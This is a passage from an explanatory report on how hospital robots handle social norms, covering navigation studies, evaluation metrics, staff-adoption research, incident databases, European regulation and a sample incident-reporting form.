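The researchers simulated doorways, corridors, a robot approaching a bed as a staff member left it, and an intensive care unit. In the emergency scenario, staff suddenly ran across the robot's path to a patient having a heart attack. In five scenarios, the researchers ran CoHAN and an ordinary planner ten times each and measured success, path length, time and the smallest distance from a person.

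| Scenario | Success, CoHAN | Success, ordinary planner | Smallest distance, CoHAN | Smallest distance, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a bed | 76% | Failed | 0.51 m | Collision |
| Narrow corridor | 50% | 100% | 1.19 m | 2.98 m |
| Wide corridor | 100% | 100% | 0.89 m | 0.50 m |
| Crowded intensive care | 72% | 50% | Collision | Collision |
| Emergency in intensive care | 50% | Failed | Collision | Collision |

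(Ten runs scored only as success or failure cannot produce 76% or 72%, so the study must have counted success differently in those two scenarios.) CoHAN was clearly better near the bed and gave people more room in the wide corridor. In the emergency, it sometimes went round the running staff or found a safe place to stop. At other times staff ran into it, partly because it predicted the paths of only two people when many more were coming.

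The narrow corridor was the exception. The study counted a run there as successful if the robot recognised that it was blocked and gave up. The ordinary planner did this every time, in about 35 seconds. CoHAN took 94 seconds on average, and in half the runs it got stuck and could not continue. In a separate test, the simulated person never stopped walking, so the robot never switched to reversing, and the two always collided. The study attributes the collisions to the person, who might have been looking at a phone. But it is ordinary for someone on a ward to hurry along while reading a patient's notes, and a robot should be able to handle that.

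Forty participants at the hospital watched ten videos of the simulated robot and rated its behaviour from 1 to 5. The average rating was equivalent to about 82%, and nobody gave less than 3. Ratings hardly differed between scenarios, even when the robot blocked someone's way. The study concludes that people would tolerate such behaviour, but the participants lost no time when the simulated robot blocked a corridor. The Danish porters, who had to wait behind real robots, were much less tolerant.

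CoHAN also doesn't estimate acuity, so it treats a doctor running to a heart attack patient much like anyone else moving at that speed. A robot in an emergency department would probably need something like SafeDQN to choose the route and something like CoHAN to navigate around the people on it.

### When keeping clear leaves the robot stuck

A robot that is heavily penalised for passing close to people may have no acceptable move. In the two-route example, suppose a trolley blocks the long route and the penalty for passing the patient is 0.90. The short route then scores −0.06. If waiting carries no penalty, the robot gets its best score by never setting off. That may be right for a linen delivery, provided the robot is parked out of the way. If it is already in the corridor, it becomes another obstacle, like the robots that stopped too readily in the Danish basement.

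Designers can penalise waiting, and several systems in the survey penalise slow journeys. Kabir and Mysorewala warn that this may be a mistake in crowded places where safety and social norms should come first. With a penalty of 0.04 for each wait, the robot in the example would do better to pass the critical patient than to wait twice. The hospital therefore has to decide which deliveries are urgent enough to justify passing a critical patient, and set the penalties to match.

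In *Socially Integrated Navigation*, Flögel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) explain another reason robots freeze. Some robots predict where everyone will go before looking for a free path, but people's movements are so uncertain that the predicted paths can cover all the available space. One remedy is to plan for the robot and the people together, as CoHAN does, because the robot can then expect others to make room too.

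Flögel and colleagues also object to giving everyone the same personal space, because a robot that always keeps 1.5 metres away will fail in a corridor where people are content to pass much closer. In their simulation, each nearby person has their own preferred distance, and the robot loses points for entering that person's space and for moving at a different speed. These scores are averaged across people and added to the robot's usual reward for reaching its goal. In simulation, the trained robot reached its goals more efficiently than one with a fixed social distance and had less negative effect on the people around it.

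Rewarding a robot for matching people's speed would suit a corridor where people are walking at an ordinary pace. In an emergency department, it could encourage the robot to hurry alongside a running team when it should get out of their way. Real people also don't score the robot's behavior, so it has to infer what they want from how they move.

### What learned robots are rewarded for

All the systems Kabir and Mysorewala surveyed reward the robot for reaching its destination and penalise it for collisions and for coming uncomfortably close to people. Some add penalties for moving against the flow of pedestrians or cutting through a group. Each addition has a drawback. For example, large forbidden zones around people make journeys inefficient, and rewarding smooth paths can limit the robot to one style of movement.

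Researchers seldom check whether the robots give way. Among the surveyed studies, 65% reported how often the robot reached its goal and 57% how often it collided, but measures of yielding, queuing or behaviour in lifts appeared only once or twice.

Only about half of the studies tried their method on a physical robot. Kabir and Mysorewala link failures outside simulation to human behaviour that the simulation left out, noisy sensors and people hidden from view. Sensors, motors and small onboard computers also cause delays absent from simulation. The remedies they describe include letting the learned program propose moves while separate software enforces safety limits, and collecting people's comfort ratings to train a measure that predicts them.

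### Calling on a slower model

A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, might recognise things that a simple learned program misses, such as the difference between a teaching round and a resuscitation. But these models are slow, so the HUMA system, described in *Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, July 2026), uses one only part of the time. HUMA normally relies on Falcon, a fast program trained by reinforcement learning, and switches to the vision-language model when the robot has recently spent too much time close to people.

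The model receives a picture and a description of where the goal is, and returns a short list of moves. A coloured map of distances with outlines drawn over it gave the best results, and took about 2.4 seconds to process, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary colour image. It would probably also reveal less about patients, but it would hide uniforms and equipment that might help the model interpret the scene.

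A nurse walking briskly at 1.5 metres a second covers 3.6 metres in 2.4 seconds. HUMA calls the model only after someone has come close, so the nurse may well have passed the robot or bumped into it before the model responds. This delay didn't matter in the main tests because the simulation paused while the model ran. Ahmadi and colleagues also tested HUMA with more realistic timing on one set of simulated buildings.

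| Method | Reached the goal | Runs with a collision with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon alone | 56.3% | 41.2% |
| NavThinker, another learned system | 59.5% | 39.1% |
| HUMA, world frozen | 62.1% | 34.5% |
| HUMA, realistic timing | 56.9% | 40.2% |

With realistic timing, HUMA was hardly better than the fast program it was meant to improve, and slightly worse than NavThinker. These comparisons are approximate because the figures for the other two programs come from earlier papers. On a second set of buildings, HUMA reached the goal in 70.4% of runs and Falcon in 51.7%, but Ahmadi and colleagues give no realistic-timing result for those buildings. The simulations used buildings such as homes, offices and gyms, not hospitals, and even the best collision rate, 20.8%, would be far too high for a ward.

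The most sensitive trigger the researchers tried called the model about three times as often as the best one, but its collision rate was higher, at 42.5% compared with 34.5%. The model also tended to deal with the immediate situation and then fill the rest of its plan with "forward". The researchers suggest shorter plans, faster hardware or smaller models, and a trigger based on where people are about to be.

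A trigger based on distance also misses socially difficult situations that are still far away. A robot that sees a bed coming from the far end of a corridor has time to wait two seconds for advice and then pull aside. By the time the bed is a metre away, the robot needs to move at once.

HUMA has also run on a physical humanoid robot called Mirokaï, which went around a chair and then a person. An external motion-capture system tracked where people were. A hospital would need something similar, or better sensors on the robot.

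### Copying people's biases

Robots can also learn to navigate by imitating people, so designers do not have to specify every courtesy as a number. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, object that people do not treat everyone equally, and that a robot trained on their behaviour may not either. One published model they examined took gender into account when setting how close a robot should come to someone, and never allowed it into the nearer zone around a woman. A hospital robot with those rules might hand medicine to a man at his bedside but stop farther away from a woman in the next bed.

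Hurtado and colleagues also describe a hypothetical hospital robot that learns from past records in what order to deliver medicines. The robot might learn that women can wait if they have historically waited longer in emergency rooms, or it might leave men until later if the records suggest that they tolerate more pain.

SafeDQN could pick up similar biases through its estimate of acuity, even though it does not imitate people's routes. If staff pay less attention to some groups of patients, those patients will have fewer people around them, so the robot will class them as less ill and pass them more often. The program that counts people may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Hurtado and colleagues cite research in which image-recognition systems made more errors with darker-skinned pedestrians. If SafeDQN's detector had the same fault, it could miss darker-skinned staff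 at a bedside and underestimate how ill the patient was.

As a remedy, they propose that the robot keep learning after it starts work. It would log its encounters, including distances, speeds and collisions, and software would sort similar encounters into groups. If one group consisted largely of encounters with, say, women or older people, and there was no good reason for the difference, the system would reduce the reward for that behaviour and retrain the robot. Slowing down near older people would be acceptable, because they may need more time to move.

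Hurtado and colleagues have not tested this on a robot. The simplest version also requires the robot to record people's gender, age or race, which many patients would dislike. Hurtado and colleagues suggest that the software could instead work without this information, by looking for unexplained groups and alerting someone to investigate.

In an emergency department, differences in how a robot treats patients would often reflect both bias and good reasons. For example, older patients may be critically ill more often, so a robot that works properly might keep further away from them on average. To separate the two, the hospital could compare patients whom nurses had placed in the same urgency category and check whether the robot still treated some of them differently.

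## How compliance is measured and what incident records show

A hospital can easily count the deliveries its robots complete, but not the people who had to stand aside for them. In March 2026, Moscow put six delivery robots into two hospitals, mostly to carry laboratory samples and medicines. The deputy mayor, Anastasia Rakova, announced the first three months' results in *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (mskagency.ru, 2026), a report by the city's news agency. The last row of the table is calculated from her figures.

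| | Pirogov Hospital No. 1 | Filatov Hospital No. 15 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Successful deliveries | 2,685 | 1,905 | 4,590 |
| Distance driven | 1,682 km | 360 km | 2,042 km |
| Goods carried | About 1.5 tonnes | About 0.7 tonnes | About 2.2 tonnes |
| Distance per delivery | 626 m | 189 m | 445 m |

Rakova said the robots had saved staff nearly 3,000 hours, or about 39 minutes per delivery. That is hard to reconcile with the distances, because someone walking at five kilometres an hour would cover all 2,042 kilometres in about 410 hours. Most of the saving would have to come from something else, such as less time waiting for lifts or queuing at the pharmacy. Rakova also said a survey had found staff were satisfied with the robots, but gave no figures from it.

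The delivery totals don't show whether the robots behaved well. The robots could have reached the same totals by pulling aside for every bed they met or by delaying one on every trip, and the totals include only successful deliveries.

### Forty studies of hospital staff

Research on hospital staff gives a better idea of what goes wrong. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* reviews 40 peer-reviewed studies in English, all published since the start of 2009. The researchers selected them from 501 papers found in a May 2023 search of one database, Web of Science, and at least two researchers took part in each stage of screening. They coded the studies line by line, grouped the findings into seven barriers and seven factors that helped, and rated their confidence in each finding.

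| Barrier | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little knowledge, awareness or support | 14 | Staff had no scheduled time to practise |
| Resentment and scepticism | 11 | Staff feared losing their jobs |
| Too little benefit | 10 | The robot added work or errors |
| Poor functions or design | 10 | The robot was noisy or broke down |
| Poor fit with the workflow | 7 | The robot disrupted daily routines |
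| Unclear or unwelcome roles | 6 | Staff had to take on tasks they disliked |
| Loss of control | 4 | Staff kept rearranging routines around the robot |

Six of the seven barriers involve how the hospital is organised. Usefulness was the most common helpful factor, appearing in 19 studies. Four studies indicated that staff would put up with some inconvenience from a robot that really helped them. This supports the view that unequal benefits explained much of the hostility to the Tug.

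In a Norwegian hospital that Søraa and Fostervold studied in 2021, a transport robot took over a lift while a nurse was using it to take a patient from recovery. "It overrides the elevator because the robot was using it", she said. The nurse and patient did not have to share the lift with the robot, but they were let out in the basement and had to wait there until it had finished.

The review gives this as an example of a robot that did not fit the hospital's infrastructure. It was, but somebody had also apparently set up the lift to put a robot's errand before a patient, when most people would expect the opposite. None of the seven barriers is about manners, so violations of social norms appear under design, workflow and loss of control. Three studies also raised the concern that a talking robot could disclose confidential information.

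The numbers in the table are counts of studies, not events. Nine of the 40 studies were themselves reviews, so the same observation could be counted more than once. The review covers hospital employees, so it provides little evidence about what patients and visitors mind. Its cut-off date also excluded Mutlu and Forlizzi's 2008 study, one of the most detailed accounts of a robot annoying nurses.

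### Measuring a robot's distance from people

Engineers usually start with quantities they can compute from the paths of the robot and the people around it. The guidelines by Francis and colleagues recommend about 20 such measures, including collisions, time spent stationary and the smallest distance to a person. They suggest using these in simulation to reject bad software, then asking people about the robot in surveys tested for reliability. Many contributors to the guidelines regarded ratings from people who had experienced the robot as the gold standard, and computed measures as substitutes that are easier to obtain. The guidelines also advise reporting the spread of results as well as the average, because a robot that performs well on average may still occasionally trap someone.

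The robot's distance from people is among the most popular social measures. Kabir and Mysorewala found that 30% of the studies they surveyed reported it. But researchers do not agree on what counts as too close. *RESONATE* (2026), a test environment for service robots, puts the outer limits of a person's intimate and personal zones at 0.45 and 1.2 metres. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) puts the same limits at 0.25 and 0.45 metres.

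A robot that spends three seconds of a 30-second trip 0.4 metres from a nurse is in her intimate zone for 10% of the trip under the first set of limits, but never under the second. At 0.6 metres, it would be in her personal zone under the first set and outside both zones under the second. Francis and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state their limits and adapt them to the setting. In a corridor 2.1 metres wide, for instance, a robot cannot stay 1.2 metres from a porter while passing the bed the porter is pushing.

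The second paper also computes its social measures only for trips on which the robot reached its goal. The reason is sensible, since failed trips are often short and would distort the averages. But if a robot stops in front of a bed and stays there, the trip on which it inconvenienced people most would not affect its social score.

### Counting other people's time

Time spent stationary also measures how long the robot stops, not how much time people lose waiting for it. The robot's log could look the same whether it stops for five minutes in an empty corridor or in front of a kitchen worker and a nurse, as one did in Sønderborg. In the second case, the two workers lose ten minutes between them.

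*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) also measures people, recording how many goals per second each person reaches, how much they turn away from a direct path, and how sharply they speed up or slow down. Participants also rate their discomfort and workload. A hospital could adapt this by timing porters on a fixed route with and without robots present.

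The study also averages the person's and the robot's goals per second into a team score, which can hide a drop in the person's rate. Suppose a software change raises the robot's rate from 0.10 to 0.14 while a hospital porter's falls from 0.12 to 0.09. The team score rises from 0.110 to 0.115, although the porter gets a quarter less done.

### Do the numbers match people's opinions?

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, tested whether computed measures could replace people's judgements. They drove a real robot among people in a small laboratory, in eight situations such as overtaking, crossing and turning a blind corner. They ran each situation three times with different settings. Seventy people then watched overhead animations of the 24 runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it anticipated collisions.

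The researchers had software sort the runs into two groups, once by the ratings and once by 11 computed measures. They compared the groupings with an index on which 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than chance. The index was −0.04 with all 11 measures and 0.54 with the best five. Those five were the robot's average speed, its average smallest distance from people, the time it spent in their intimate zone, the time it spent in their personal zone, and an estimate of how much it disturbed their movement.

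A few well-chosen measures may therefore be more useful than a long list. But Trepella and colleagues found the best five by trying 2,047 combinations on only 24 runs. Some combinations would have matched well by luck, so the five need testing on new runs. None of the measures captured smoothness well. Watching dots move on a screen is also much less unsettling than having a robot come up behind you. The researchers still consider surveys the gold standard.

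Interviews can also reveal concerns that no tracking system would detect. Ohneberg and Stöbich (2025) interviewed 12 people involved in nursing at two German hospitals before a robot trial. The interviewees worried that the robot would be an obstacle or a fall risk, and that they would have to spend time teaching patients to use it. They also said that a robot with flashing lights might distress patients who had lived through a war. These concerns were expectations formed before the trial, but a hospital could easily check the lights before the robot arrived.

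| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Completed deliveries | Whether the goods arrived | The people the robot met on the way |
| Distance to people | Crowding and sudden approaches | A robot blocking a door from two metres away |
| Time blocked | How long people waited | How urgent their errands were |
| Questionnaires | Annoyance, fear and discomfort | People who cannot or do not answer |
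| Observed workarounds | The effort people make to cope | Shifts and corridors without an observer |
| Abandonment | That people stopped using the robot | Why they stopped |

Workarounds can make a robot score better on the other measures than it should. Researchers told Francis and colleagues about robots that had a good record around their developers and then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way, as the nurses on the Swedish ward did with RobCab.

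### Seven weeks with a patrol robot

A study in Badalona, near Barcelona, combined several of these measures. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) describes how two researchers spent eight months designing a robot with staff on a ward for older patients with bone and joint problems. The researchers drove a simple version around the ward by remote control and let staff try it. Together they settled on a robot that would patrol the rooms and send an alert to nurses' phones if it detected someone on the floor. It could also report a closed door or a high-risk patient out of bed.

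The finished robot worked on its own for five weeks, then for another two after a three-week break for repairs and holidays. It completed 641 patrols, covered 78.2 kilometres and inspected rooms 7,656 times. Unlike the Moscow output figures, these can be compared with the robot's record in detecting falls. Three patients fell during the trial, and the robot detected none of the falls because it was either idle or in another room. It also raised many false alarms.

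Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants took part. The researchers chose five of them to illustrate different patterns of adoption.

| Pattern | What the person did |
|---|---|
| Enthusiastic high-adopter | Set up patrols, answered alarms and came to trust the robot more |
| Disillusioned high-adopter | Began keenly, then rated the robot lower as its limits became clear |
| Unconvinced mid-adopter | Used it often, apparently because managers wanted it, but rated it poorly |
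| Satisfied mid-adopter | Used it steadily and liked it, but overestimated how well they understood it |
| Non-adopter | Left it to colleagues, but understood it well enough to step in |

Each pattern comes from one person, so nobody knows how common it is. The table is still a good reason not to treat use as approval. The unconvinced participant used the robot often and would have looked like a supporter in its logs, but had lost confidence in it after lying down on the floor as a test and finding that it raised no alarm. The non-adopter had no particular objection to it, because someone else on the shift managed the patrols.

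A fall in use is just as ambiguous. Use dropped in the fourth and fifth weeks, when palliative patients and their nurses moved onto the ward. The new staff were more sceptical, but the new patients also had more visitors and staff with them, so they had less need for a robot to watch over them.

The researchers' presence may have increased use too. They regularly handed out questionnaires and stayed while people answered aloud. Some questions tested how well staff understood the robot, which could feel like an exam, and one participant planned to spend a weekend trying things out. Another admitted, "I am using it because we have to". Staff who had helped design the robot might have found it easier to criticise it to researchers they knew, or they might have wanted to spare the researchers' feelings. The study acknowledges all this but still takes the lack of a significant overall decline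 as confirmation that the robot performed well enough. That is generous, given that managers and researchers were both encouraging people to use it. One of the two researchers also worked for PAL Robotics, which makes the robot.

Some norms became apparent only once the robot was working, despite the eight months of preparation. Staff said it should greet patients before entering and its screen was too bright at night. The researchers quickly added a sound at the door and dimmed the screen. One nurse reported that several patients felt accompanied by the robot and that one did not want it in the room. The researchers did not survey the patients, so the nurse's second-hand remark is almost the only evidence of how 7,656 visits affected patients' privacy.

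### Robots in incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Its *Hospitals* page lists five entries. Four concern software: a Kenyan insurer's system for checking claims, a bed-allocation system in Brazil, a program that allegedly replaced nurses in New York, and one that allegedly recorded children's appointments in Ohio without consent. The fifth covers surgical robots and summarises a study of 8,061 malfunctions reported between 2000 and 2013, including 1,391 that ended in injury and 144 in death. The page has no entry for a delivery, disinfection, companion or telepresence robot.

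The count of five is incomplete even for this database, because an entry about a hospital employee in Baltimore who reportedly uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool appears under the hospital's name and not in the general list. A web search for "AI Incident Database hospital robot incident nursing home robot harmed resident" found no case involving a care-home robot, but it did find an AI Incident Database entry about a delivery robot that reportedly reversed into an Arizona State University employee in 2023, knocked her down and then moved towards her again.

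That case also led to a lawsuit. According to FOX 10 Phoenix, the woman was a 73-year-old parking attendant who was trying to walk behind the robot when it changed direction. A search for "hospital delivery robot injured patient or nurse lawsuit Aethon TUG collision" found her lawsuit, but none about a service robot in a hospital. In the nearest hospital case, described by JD Supra, a nurse in Arizona sued after a surgical robot's arm allegedly came loose during an operation and struck her hand and wrist. Two web searches cannot rule out other lawsuits, and a hospital may settle a complaint before it reaches court.

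The delivery robot Tug does appear in another catalogue, the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Hospital Robots Expose Patient Safety and Privacy Risks* (2022) covers the five security flaws Cynerio found. The US cybersecurity agency had already published a notice about the same flaws, so anyone adding up records from different sources could count them twice.

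A database can record a social harm even when nobody is injured. AI Incident Database's *Robot Deployed by Animal Shelter to Patrol Sidewalks outside Its Office* describes a security robot in San Francisco that residents criticised as a means of intimidating homeless people. The city ordered the shelter to stop using it on the public pavement. The case was probably recorded because it caused a public dispute that journalists could report. A nurse's wait for a lift in a basement would probably go unrecorded, because it causes no such dispute and she has a patient to look after.

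### Why rudeness leaves so few records

Most official records begin with physical harm. Employers in the United States have to log a work injury if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps someone off work. If the nurse in the corner of the Tacoma lift was only delayed, her employer would not have to log the incident. Medical device manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the FDA, but a cart that carries linen is usually not a medical device. Ultraviolet disinfection machines can be medical devices, but the best-known eye injuries from one, at the demonstration in the Philippines, became public through the press.

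A blocked corridor also tends to look like a technical fault. Whoever deals with it may restart the robot and record a navigation error without noting that two people were waiting behind it. Loss of privacy is even harder to report, because a patient may not know that the robot's camera was on. Some people, like the mail worker in Odense, do not know whom to tell.

The Fremont prognosis became widely known because the family had a recording and spoke to reporters. It still might not fit an AI incident database, because a doctor chose the words and the robot only relayed them.

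These gaps make it impossible to calculate how often robots break norms. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = encounters × share that break a norm × share of those that someone reports

Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 encounters between robots and people in a month. In the first, robots break a norm in 1% of encounters and staff report one violation in ten. In the second, robots break a norm in 10% of encounters and staff report one violation in a hundred. Both hospitals receive ten reports, although the second hospital's robots break norms ten times as often. If that hospital then encouraged staff to report more, its robots would appear to be getting worse even if their behavior hadn't changed. Public databases give neither the number of encounters nor the share of violations that people report.

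### What standards and European law require

The ISO safety standard for service robots does not require a robot to give way to a nurse in a hurry. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, goes a little further. Where people and machines share a space, designers will have to consider the psychological stress the interaction may cause. Machines that learn and act with some autonomy must, where relevant, respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and make their planned actions clear to operators. That last requirement could have helped in the Danish basement, where nobody knew why the robots had stopped. But the regulation defines operators as the people who run, move, clean or maintain a machine. A porter stuck behind a robot is not an operator, so the duty to explain does not clearly extend to him.

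The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. This requirement matters for an artificial voice on a care-home telephone but hardly affects a cart with flashing lights. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Francis and colleagues list sensors that track people's facial reactions as one way to evaluate a robot, but because of this ban, a European hospital would probably have to ask its nurses whether a robot annoyed them.

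The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which can include AI used as a safety component in certain machines. These duties include reporting serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. A grave invasion of privacy might qualify, but being stuck behind a robot for five minutes would not. The duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025.

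A hospital can still set its own standards under these rules. It could require in the purchase contract that a robot clear a doorway within 20 seconds, or that staff be able to move it by hand, and then test whether the robot complies.

### A short incident form

A hospital could use a two-minute form to record much of what the official systems miss. Anyone, including patients and visitors, should be able to fill it in, perhaps by scanning a code on the robot. The example below is invented.

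| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When and where? | Monday, 7:40 a.m., doorway between Ward 6 and the lifts |
| Which robot, and what was it doing? | Delivery robot 2, bringing clean linen |
| What happened? | It stopped in the doorway and kept asking us to step back. The patient had a walking frame and could not |
| What would you have expected from a colleague? | To wait on the other side until we were through |
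| Who was affected, and for how long? | One patient and one nursing assistant, four minutes each |
| Was anyone hurt, frightened or exposed? | Not hurt. The patient was frightened and had to sit down |
| What did you do about it? | Fetched a chair, pressed the stop button and pushed the robot aside |
| Has this happened before? | Yes, about twice a week |
| Who will deal with it, and by when? | Logistics supervisor, by Friday: add a waiting place before the door |

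The question about a colleague is the most important, because the answer puts the unwritten norm into words. An engineer can then turn it into a rule or a waiting place. The question about what people did captures the workaround, which would otherwise go unrecorded once the corridor was clear. The form leaves out the patient's name because it isn't needed to change where a robot waits. The supervisor should also tell the nursing assistant what has changed, or she may not fill in another form.

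Forms alone would still not give a rate, because someone also has to count the uneventful encounters, as the researchers in the Vienna lobby did. A hospital could send an observer to a few randomly chosen shifts. If people had to wait for the robot in 9 of 120 encounters, the rate would be 7.5%, and the true figure could plausibly be between about 4% and 14%. If staff had filed forms for three of those nine, the hospital could also make a first, very rough estimate of how many violations go unreported. The observer should watch inconspicuously, because staff who know that someone is counting may fill in more forms than usual.
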